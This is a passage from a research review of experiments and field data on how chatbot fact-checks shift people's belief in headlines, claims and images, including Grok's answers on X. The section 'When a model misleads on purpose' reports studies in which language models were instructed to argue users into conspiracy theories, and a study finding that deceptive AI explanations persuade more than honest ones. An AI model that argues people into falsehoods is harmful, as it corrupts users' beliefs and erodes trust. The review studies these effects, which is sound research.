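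Discernment, measured here as the gap between belief in true and false headlines, was 4.5 points lower among people who always saw ChatGPT's assessment than in the control group, with an interval from 10 points lower to 1 point higher. Among people who could choose whether to see the assessment, discernment was almost the same as in the control group.

The model, GPT-3.5, had no web search. It correctly identified 18 of the 20 false headlines but only three of the 20 true ones. It called four true headlines false and was unsure about the other 13. Of its 25 definite verdicts, 22 were "false", so they gave people little help in telling true headlines from false ones. The four errors lowered belief in those true headlines by 12.8 points compared with the control group. The control group rated the same four headlines, so their difficulty cannot explain this difference, whereas it might explain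 the results in the GPT-5.1 experiments.

Another group read fact-checks by people, which gave the correct answer for every headline. Discernment in this group was 18 points higher than in the control group. This is weak evidence that people prefer human sources, because the human fact-checks were also far more accurate than the model's, and the researchers recruited this group a year after the others.

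He and colleagues suggest that their chatbot did better because it was set up for fact-checking and had live search, the headlines were all recent, and participants could ask it questions instead of reading a fixed answer. The largest factor was probably accuracy on true headlines, which rose from 15% to at least 80%. But the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell how much the conversation contributed. DeVerna made a similar point to PsyPost, noting that the version of ChatGPT was outdated and that participants saw only one response.

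In the group that could choose whether to open ChatGPT's assessments, people who opened the assessment of a false headline were 29 points more likely to believe the headline than people who didn't, even when the assessment correctly labelled it false. Because people chose which assessments to open, this doesn't show that reading them increased belief. People may look up stories they are already inclined to believe and then disregard an answer they dislike.

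### Answers that leave the question open

A chatbot could avoid some errors by answering that it doesn't know, but people do not always treat such an answer as neutral. GPT-3.5 gave uncertain answers about two of the false headlines, and belief in those headlines was 9.1 points higher among people who saw its assessment. In the two experiments with GPT-5.1, the answer "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines by about half a point or more, but it raised trust in true headlines in one experiment and lowered it in the other.

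The wording may explain part of the difference. GPT-3.5 often began by calling a claim possible, then said it had no information, and a reader could take that as mild support. "Unverifiable" at the top of a reply sounds more like a warning. This is a guess, though, because one side of the comparison has only two headlines.

The absence of a label can also mislead people. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), participants judged news posts, some with correct labels identifying their images as AI-generated. They used the presence or absence of a label to decide whether a post was true, and became more likely to believe false posts with human-made images, which had no label. A chatbot that correctly finds no sign of AI generation in an old photograph could have the same effect, because the user might take its answer as confirmation of a false caption.

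### A wrong explanation beside a correct one

Han, Ma and colleagues tested longer explanations in *Beyond Detection*. Their system, ED2D, has several copies of GPT-4o debate whether a claim is true, using evidence from Wikipedia, while others judge. It correctly classified 349 of 448 claims (78%) that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined in the first half of 2025.

The researchers then recruited 200 people. Half judged claims the system had classified correctly, and half judged claims it had got wrong. Within each half, 25 people saw only the claims, 25 read the AI debate and its verdict, 25 read the Snopes article, and 25 read both. Everybody judged ten true and ten false claims.

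| Claims | No explanation | AI debate | Snopes | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, AI correct | 63.6% | 80.4% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| True, AI correct | 67.4% | 81.2% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| False, AI wrong | 59.6% | 42.0% | 81.2% | 68.0% |
| True, AI wrong | 68.8% | 52.0% | 82.8% | 75.6% |

When the AI debate reached the correct verdict, it raised people's accuracy by about 15 points. Han and colleagues describe this as comparable to expert fact-checking, although Snopes did five to eight points better. When the debate reached the wrong verdict, accuracy fell by about 17 points, to 47%, even though the researchers had told participants that some explanations might come from an AI and be unreliable, and had paid bonuses for correct answers.

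Reading the Snopes article as well repaired most of the damage, but not all of it. On the claims that the AI had misjudged, people who read both explanations were 7 to 13 percentage points less accurate than people who read Snopes alone. On the other claims, they were 2 to 4 points more accurate. If each type of claim is weighted by its frequency among the 448, these effects cancel out, and accuracy would be about 86% with either Snopes alone or both. The AI debate alone would still raise accuracy to 73%, from 65% with neither.

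Si, Goyal and colleagues found a similar result in an earlier experiment with 80 crowdworkers, reported in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. A model's explanations helped people check claims, except when the explanations were convincingly wrong.

Han and colleagues also tested whether the benefit carried over to new claims. After the main task, participants who had seen correct explanations judged ten new claims without help. Those who had read AI debates got 75.9% right, compared with 66.9% in the control group. This is more encouraging than the results on news images, but the claims were text, the test came immediately afterwards, and with 25 people per group, the nine-point difference has a margin of error of roughly the same size. The people who had read wrong explanations did not take this test, so it can't show whether wrong explanations also harm later judgement.

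### When a model misleads on purpose

A chatbot can give a wrong answer by mistake, even though its instructions ask for the right one, or because someone has instructed it to promote a falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested the second case with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. The team had released the first three of the four experiments, all with GPT-4o, in January 2026 as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.

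With its safeguards removed, GPT-4o raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version, with safeguards, had similar effects (11.9 up and 12.9 down). The averages don't show that large changes were more common when the model argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

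In both experiments, people rated the chatbot's arguments for the conspiracy as stronger and more informative than its arguments against it, so their impressions of the chatbot did not help them notice that it was wrong. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an experiment with 1,192 people, likewise found that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones.

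Restricting GPT-4o to accurate claims cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points, but the model could still lower belief by 11.0 points. Some of this difference arose because the model ended up arguing against the theory once it began to list real facts. But accurate statements can still support a false conclusion. In the two experiments without this restriction, even the quarter of misleading conversations whose claims were most accurate raised belief by about 11 points. Claude's answer about the picture of Trump and Harp may have gone wrong in a similar way, without any intent to deceive.

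In the fourth experiment, which used newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when they argued for a theory and lowered it by 17 to 25 when they argued against. When told to raise belief, GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points. People were more cautious in public than in private. Conversations against a theory cut the share of people willing to post in support of it by 24 percentage points, while conversations in favour raised it by nine points at most.

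#### Undoing the damage

The researchers could not leave people with false beliefs, so everyone who had talked to a misleading model was then debriefed. Participants read that the AI might have used false information, and GPT-4o rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points during the debriefing and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second, it ended 3.2 points below its starting point.

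False beliefs from a chatbot are therefore not especially hard to correct, at least within minutes of the conversation that produced them. Participants gave their last rating straight after the debriefing, so these results do not show whether the false belief returns later. In everyday use, nobody debriefs people whom a chatbot has misled about a picture, and they have no particular reason to ask again.

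### How accurate a chatbot has to be

Since people follow both correct and wrong answers, a chatbot can raise or lower their accuracy, depending on how often it is right. A simple calculation shows where the balance lies. Let p be people's accuracy before the conversation and q the model's accuracy on the same items. Let c be the chance that a person switches when the model contradicts them, and s the chance that they stay when it agrees. Then:

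final accuracy = q[ps + (1 − p)c] + (1 − q)[p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − s)]

The first bracket covers items that the model judges correctly. People who were right stay right with probability s, and people who were wrong switch with probability c. The second bracket covers items that the model gets wrong. People who were right stay right only if they resist the model, and people who were wrong become right only if they abandon an answer that the model has just confirmed.

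In the month-long experiment, c was 0.81 and s was 0.99. With p at 0.60, as in the single-session experiment, final accuracy is about 92% if the model is always right and 76% if it is right on 80% of items. If the model is right on about 60% of items, accuracy does not improve.

It is no coincidence that this break-even point almost equals people's own accuracy. If nobody abandons a confirmed answer (s = 1), the formula reduces to:

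final accuracy = p + c(q − p)

People's accuracy then moves 81% of the way towards the model's, whether the model is more or less accurate than they are. Making the chatbot more persuasive raises this share, c, so a model that is more accurate than its users helps them more, and one that is less accurate harms them more.

### Do people follow wrong answers as readily?

The calculation assumes that a wrong verdict changes people's minds as often as a correct one, which the image experiments can't test.

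The results of He and colleagues suggest that the assumption is somewhat pessimistic. In their first experiment, wrong verdicts shifted trust by 0.71 points and correct ones by 0.86, averaged over true and false headlines, a ratio of 82%. In the second, the ratio was 66%. If people changed their answers in the same proportions, the break-even point would fall from 60% to between 50% and 55%. But a one-point fall in trust may or may not turn belief into disbelief, so the proportions for answers could differ.

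The experiment by Han and colleagues measured answers directly and found that, on average, 34.5% were wrong without an explanation. Correct AI explanations reduced that share by 15.3 percentage points, or 44% of the mistakes. On the claims that the AI misjudged, 64.2% of answers were right without an explanation, and wrong explanations reduced that share by 17.2 points, or 27% of the correct answers. Wrong explanations were thus about 60% as effective as correct ones at changing answers, assuming that an explanation that agreed with a person's answer did not change it.

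*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the same ratio across ten datasets, including judgements of skin lesions, deepfake videos and news headlines. When AI advice contradicted people, they adopted it in 34% of cases if it was correct and 20% if it was wrong. They mostly kept their first answer either way. People in the month-long image experiment switched four times out of five, and they might also have resisted wrong answers less.

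The next table shows the difference this makes when people start at 60% accuracy. The last column assumes that people change their judgement 60% as often when the model contradicts them wrongly as when it contradicts them correctly, and that the model's mistakes are unrelated to theirs.

| Model's accuracy | Final accuracy if people follow wrong answers equally readily | Final accuracy if they follow wrong answers 60% as readily |
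|---|---|---|
| 100% | 92% | 92% |
| 89% | 83% | 85% |
| 80% | 76% | 80% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% |
| 40% | 44% | 55% |

The 89% row uses GPT-4o's accuracy on the 55 items that Rani and colleagues screened. A chatbot that accurate would clearly help under either assumption. But in some audits, chatbots were wrong more often than right on the hard cases, and asking one about such cases could leave people worse off than not asking. Resistance to wrong answers lowers the break-even accuracy only to about 47%.

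An average gain in accuracy can also hide losses on images the model misjudges. On those, accuracy would fall from 60% to 12% if people followed wrong answers as readily as correct ones, or to 31% if they resisted wrong answers more. People judging alone tend to make different mistakes from one another, but a chatbot that gives everyone the same wrong verdict on an image could mislead most of the people who ask about it.

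Researchers could measure how often people give up a correct judgement about a news image after talking to a model that is wrong by keeping the items the model misjudges. If Rani and colleagues had kept the six items they removed, their 67 participants would have had about 88 conversations about them. In roughly 64 of these, the participant would have started with the correct answer, which is enough to estimate that rate to within about 12 percentage points. A debriefing like the one Costello, Pelrine and colleagues used could then correct any false beliefs before people left.

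## Fact-checking requests to chatbots on social media

People on X, formerly Twitter, have asked chatbots to check posts well over a million times, but nobody knows how many of the answers corrected a mistake. A user replies to a post, tags Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, and asks something like "is this true?" Grok answers publicly below the question. The AI search company Perplexity runs a similar account. Researchers have collected large numbers of these exchanges and can see what people asked and what the chatbots answered, but not what anyone believed before or afterwards.

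### Who asks, and how reliable the answers are

For *@Grok Is This True?* (2026), Renault, Mosleh and Rand tried to collect every English-language fact-checking request made to the two accounts between February and September 2025. The latest version of the paper, from September 2026, reports 1,555,275 requests, as Wack and Warren note in *Fact-check?* (2026). The February 2026 version reported 1,671,841, or 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. The results below on who asked, how often the bots agreed and how people responded also come from the February version.

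Most requests concerned politics, economics and current events. Republicans were 59% more likely to use Grok and Democrats 16% more likely to use Perplexity, according to Rand's own summary. Users from both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans, and both bots were more likely to rate those posts inaccurate.

When both bots rated the same post, they agreed 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called the post true and the other called it false.

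For the latest version, three professional fact-checkers rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain. Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. Because the fact-checkers often disagreed too, Grok-3 didn't necessarily get 42% of the posts wrong. If all three fact-checkers rated every post, even a bot that always gave the majority rating would agree with an individual fact-checker no more than about 80% of the time.

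The results in the February version were less favourable to Grok. On 100 posts, the bot agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5% of the time, significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other (64.0%). Neither sample shows how well Grok judges pictures, and audits have found that chatbots make serious mistakes with them.

#### How people respond to the answers

Renault and colleagues also ran a preregistered survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, in which seeing a chatbot's fact-check moved participants' beliefs towards its verdict. The abstract describes the effect as comparable to those in studies of professional fact-checking, but gives no figure. When participants knew which model had written the fact-check, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. The abstract does not state the direction of this difference, but presumably Republicans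 gave Grok's verdicts more weight, since they also use it more.

This seems to conflict with the experiments by He and colleagues, in which a chatbot's politics made little difference to its influence. But their chatbots had no public reputation, whereas Grok's owner has well-known political views. A chatbot's reputation may therefore matter more than the slant of its answers. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) supports this. In its experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception with ChatGPT for three rounds. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party made the conversation 28% less persuasive.

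### Requests about pictures and videos

About half of the posts that people ask Grok about contain a picture or video. This estimate is based on figures in *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026), which used a random sample of 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025. Many of these requests were unrelated to authenticity. Only 17.8% asked Grok to verify something, while others asked it to name a person in a picture or redraw a photograph as a cartoon.

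Wack and Warren looked only at requests for verification. They took a 10% random sample of the replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true" or "fact-check this", for a total of 47,899 requests. A language model sorted the answered requests by what the user asked about. Of these, 5% concerned whether an image or video was authentic, a category that includes real footage with a false description.

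The true share is probably higher. The search phrases did not include "is this real" or "is this AI", which are natural ways to ask about a picture. The model that sorted the requests was also given only text, so it could easily have classified a bare "is this true?" below a picture as a question about the caption. Even 5% would be roughly 24,000 requests in two months.

#### One video, hundreds of answers

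Questions about footage can become much more common during a war. For *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab examined about 130,000 posts that Grok wrote from 12 to 15 June 2025 about the conflict. Nearly half concerned misinformation and verification, including fake videos and unconfirmed claims.

One AI-generated video of Tel Aviv's airport in ruins received more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted that it was real and challenged people to check with Grok. Grok contradicted him, but other users then tagged it in 353 posts, and it answered 312 of those posts. At first, 31% of its answers confirmed the damage in Tel Aviv, and another 3% confirmed damage but placed it at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute, so whether a user got the right answer depended partly on chance.

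Grok's answers improved after a Community Note appeared below the video. Community Notes is X's volunteer fact-checking system, which displays a note once contributors with different rating histories agree that it is helpful. Grok cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, but still occasionally called the footage real.

In another case, Grok judged an AI-generated video of collapsing buildings to be real, citing accurate coverage of the conflict by CNN, CBS News and Newsweek. Search is less useful for checking fabricated pictures of a real event, because confirming the event does not show that the pictures are genuine. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Grok still missed some manipulated material during the 2026 war with Iran.

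Grok has also cast doubt on genuine photographs. In June 2025, it suggested that pictures posted by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, dated from the 2021 withdrawal from Afghanistan. In another answer, it claimed that a reverse image search had failed to find their exact source. Wrong answers can spread beyond the person who asked for them. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* describes a user who posted a screenshot of the second answer with the accusation "You're sharing fake photos".

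#### Little help from Community Notes

Grok usually has no Community Note to rely on. Bobek and colleagues found that only 4.9% of the posts people asked about ever received a note, and 0.9% received one that other contributors rated helpful enough to display. Their figures imply that, of these posts, about 1.5% of those with pictures or videos had a displayed note, compared with 0.3% of those without. On 85.7% of the posts that eventually displayed a note, somebody had asked Grok before the note appeared.

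Grok may also be reducing the number of Community Notes. The publication Indicator describes a study by Zhou and Hou that used earlier trends to estimate how active Community Notes would have been without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch, the numbers of contributors, notes, ratings and requests for notes were all lower than estimated. Other changes on X at the time could have contributed.

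Community Notes cannot publicly confirm that a doubted picture is genuine, because X displays only notes that call a post misleading. In the sample collected by Wack and Warren, contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming posts, and X displayed none of them. Grok can confirm that a post is accurate, and it rated 51.4% of posts true among those on which it gave a clear verdict. In a smaller sample, a search-based Perplexity model gave the same verdict on 84% of the posts Grok rated true and 80% of those it rated false, though the two models may make some of the same mistakes.

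Wack and Warren conclude that people doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because some people who ask a chatbot about a post may believe it and want confirmation.

### How long the exchanges last

Neither Bobek and colleagues nor Wack and Warren count how many messages people exchanged with Grok about a post. In the first study, the median answer from Grok had 44 views, no likes and no replies, so at most half of its answers could have led to a second round of conversation. The share is probably lower, since some replies must have come from people other than the one who asked.

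The same study found that 76.8% of users asked Grok something only once, which Bobek and colleagues take as a sign of shallow use. However, a random sample of exchanges makes regular users look like occasional ones. The study's 169,137 exchanges cover nearly three months, whereas DFRLab reports that Grok published about 450,000 posts in four days that June. If the sample caught 5% of all exchanges, someone who had asked ten questions would have a 60% chance of not appearing in it and, if they did appear, an almost 80% chance of looking like a one-time user. Many of the apparent one-time users may therefore have used Grok regularly.

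*@GrokSet* (2026) collects 182,707 public threads involving Grok, with an average of six posts per thread. This average is weak evidence of longer conversations with Grok, because the dataset excludes threads with fewer than two turns and includes posts by bystanders. A six-post thread could consist of three people arguing with each other and one answer from Grok.

Most answers contain little that a reader could check. In the sample from early 2026, 30.4% named a source or gave a link, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no evidence. This may limit their effect, since conversations about conspiracy theories were much less effective without facts and arguments.

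### What the requests do not reveal about belief

Three people might ask Grok about the same AI-generated picture. One thinks it is real and wants confirmation, one suspects it is fake, and one knows it is fake and wants to embarrass whoever posted it. All three could write "@grok is this true?" and receive the same answer, but only the first has a mistaken belief to correct.

Mockery of this kind is fairly common. Wack and Warren used a language model to identify insincere requests, and it classified 24.4% of the whole sample as rhetorical or as containing no question. The share was about 14% in their main analysis, which left out deleted posts and replies. Both figures are rough because people's intentions had to be inferred from a few words.

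It is just as hard to tell how the answer affected the user. A user who writes nothing more may have accepted it, rejected it or never read it. Users who reply are unlikely to be typical, because those who disagree have more reason to write back. Wack and Warren acknowledge that they did not observe whether people changed their beliefs, and Bobek and colleagues did not measure whether people trusted the answers. Public posts also don't show whether anyone remembered the correction a month later.

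To measure corrections on X, researchers would have to record people's first judgements quickly, since Grok's median response time in early 2026 was 59 seconds. A browser extension could ask volunteers to rate an image's authenticity when they tag the bot, after they read its answer, and again a few weeks later.

#### A chosen question and an assigned conversation

In the month-long experiment by Rani and colleagues, people could discuss each assigned picture for up to nine rounds with a model that had already been given their answer. On X, the user chooses the post, usually gives no reason for asking, and gets a short public reply.

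A short answer can still persuade people, as Costello and colleagues found when they tested single messages. But those messages addressed each person's own reasons, and Grok cannot do that if it receives only the question "is this true?" Its answer may work more like the plain "false" label that Guo and colleagues tested, which also lowered belief.

People who choose to ask may also be easier to correct than participants in an experiment, because many are already unsure and want to know. People who are confident in a mistaken judgement have little reason to ask. The month-long experiment included such people because every participant discussed every picture they were assigned. Its 21-point gain therefore does not measure how much Grok improves people's judgement of the pictures in their feeds, even if Grok were always right. Most people who see a misleading picture may never ask about it.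 The fabricated airport video drew about one request to Grok for every 19,000 views.
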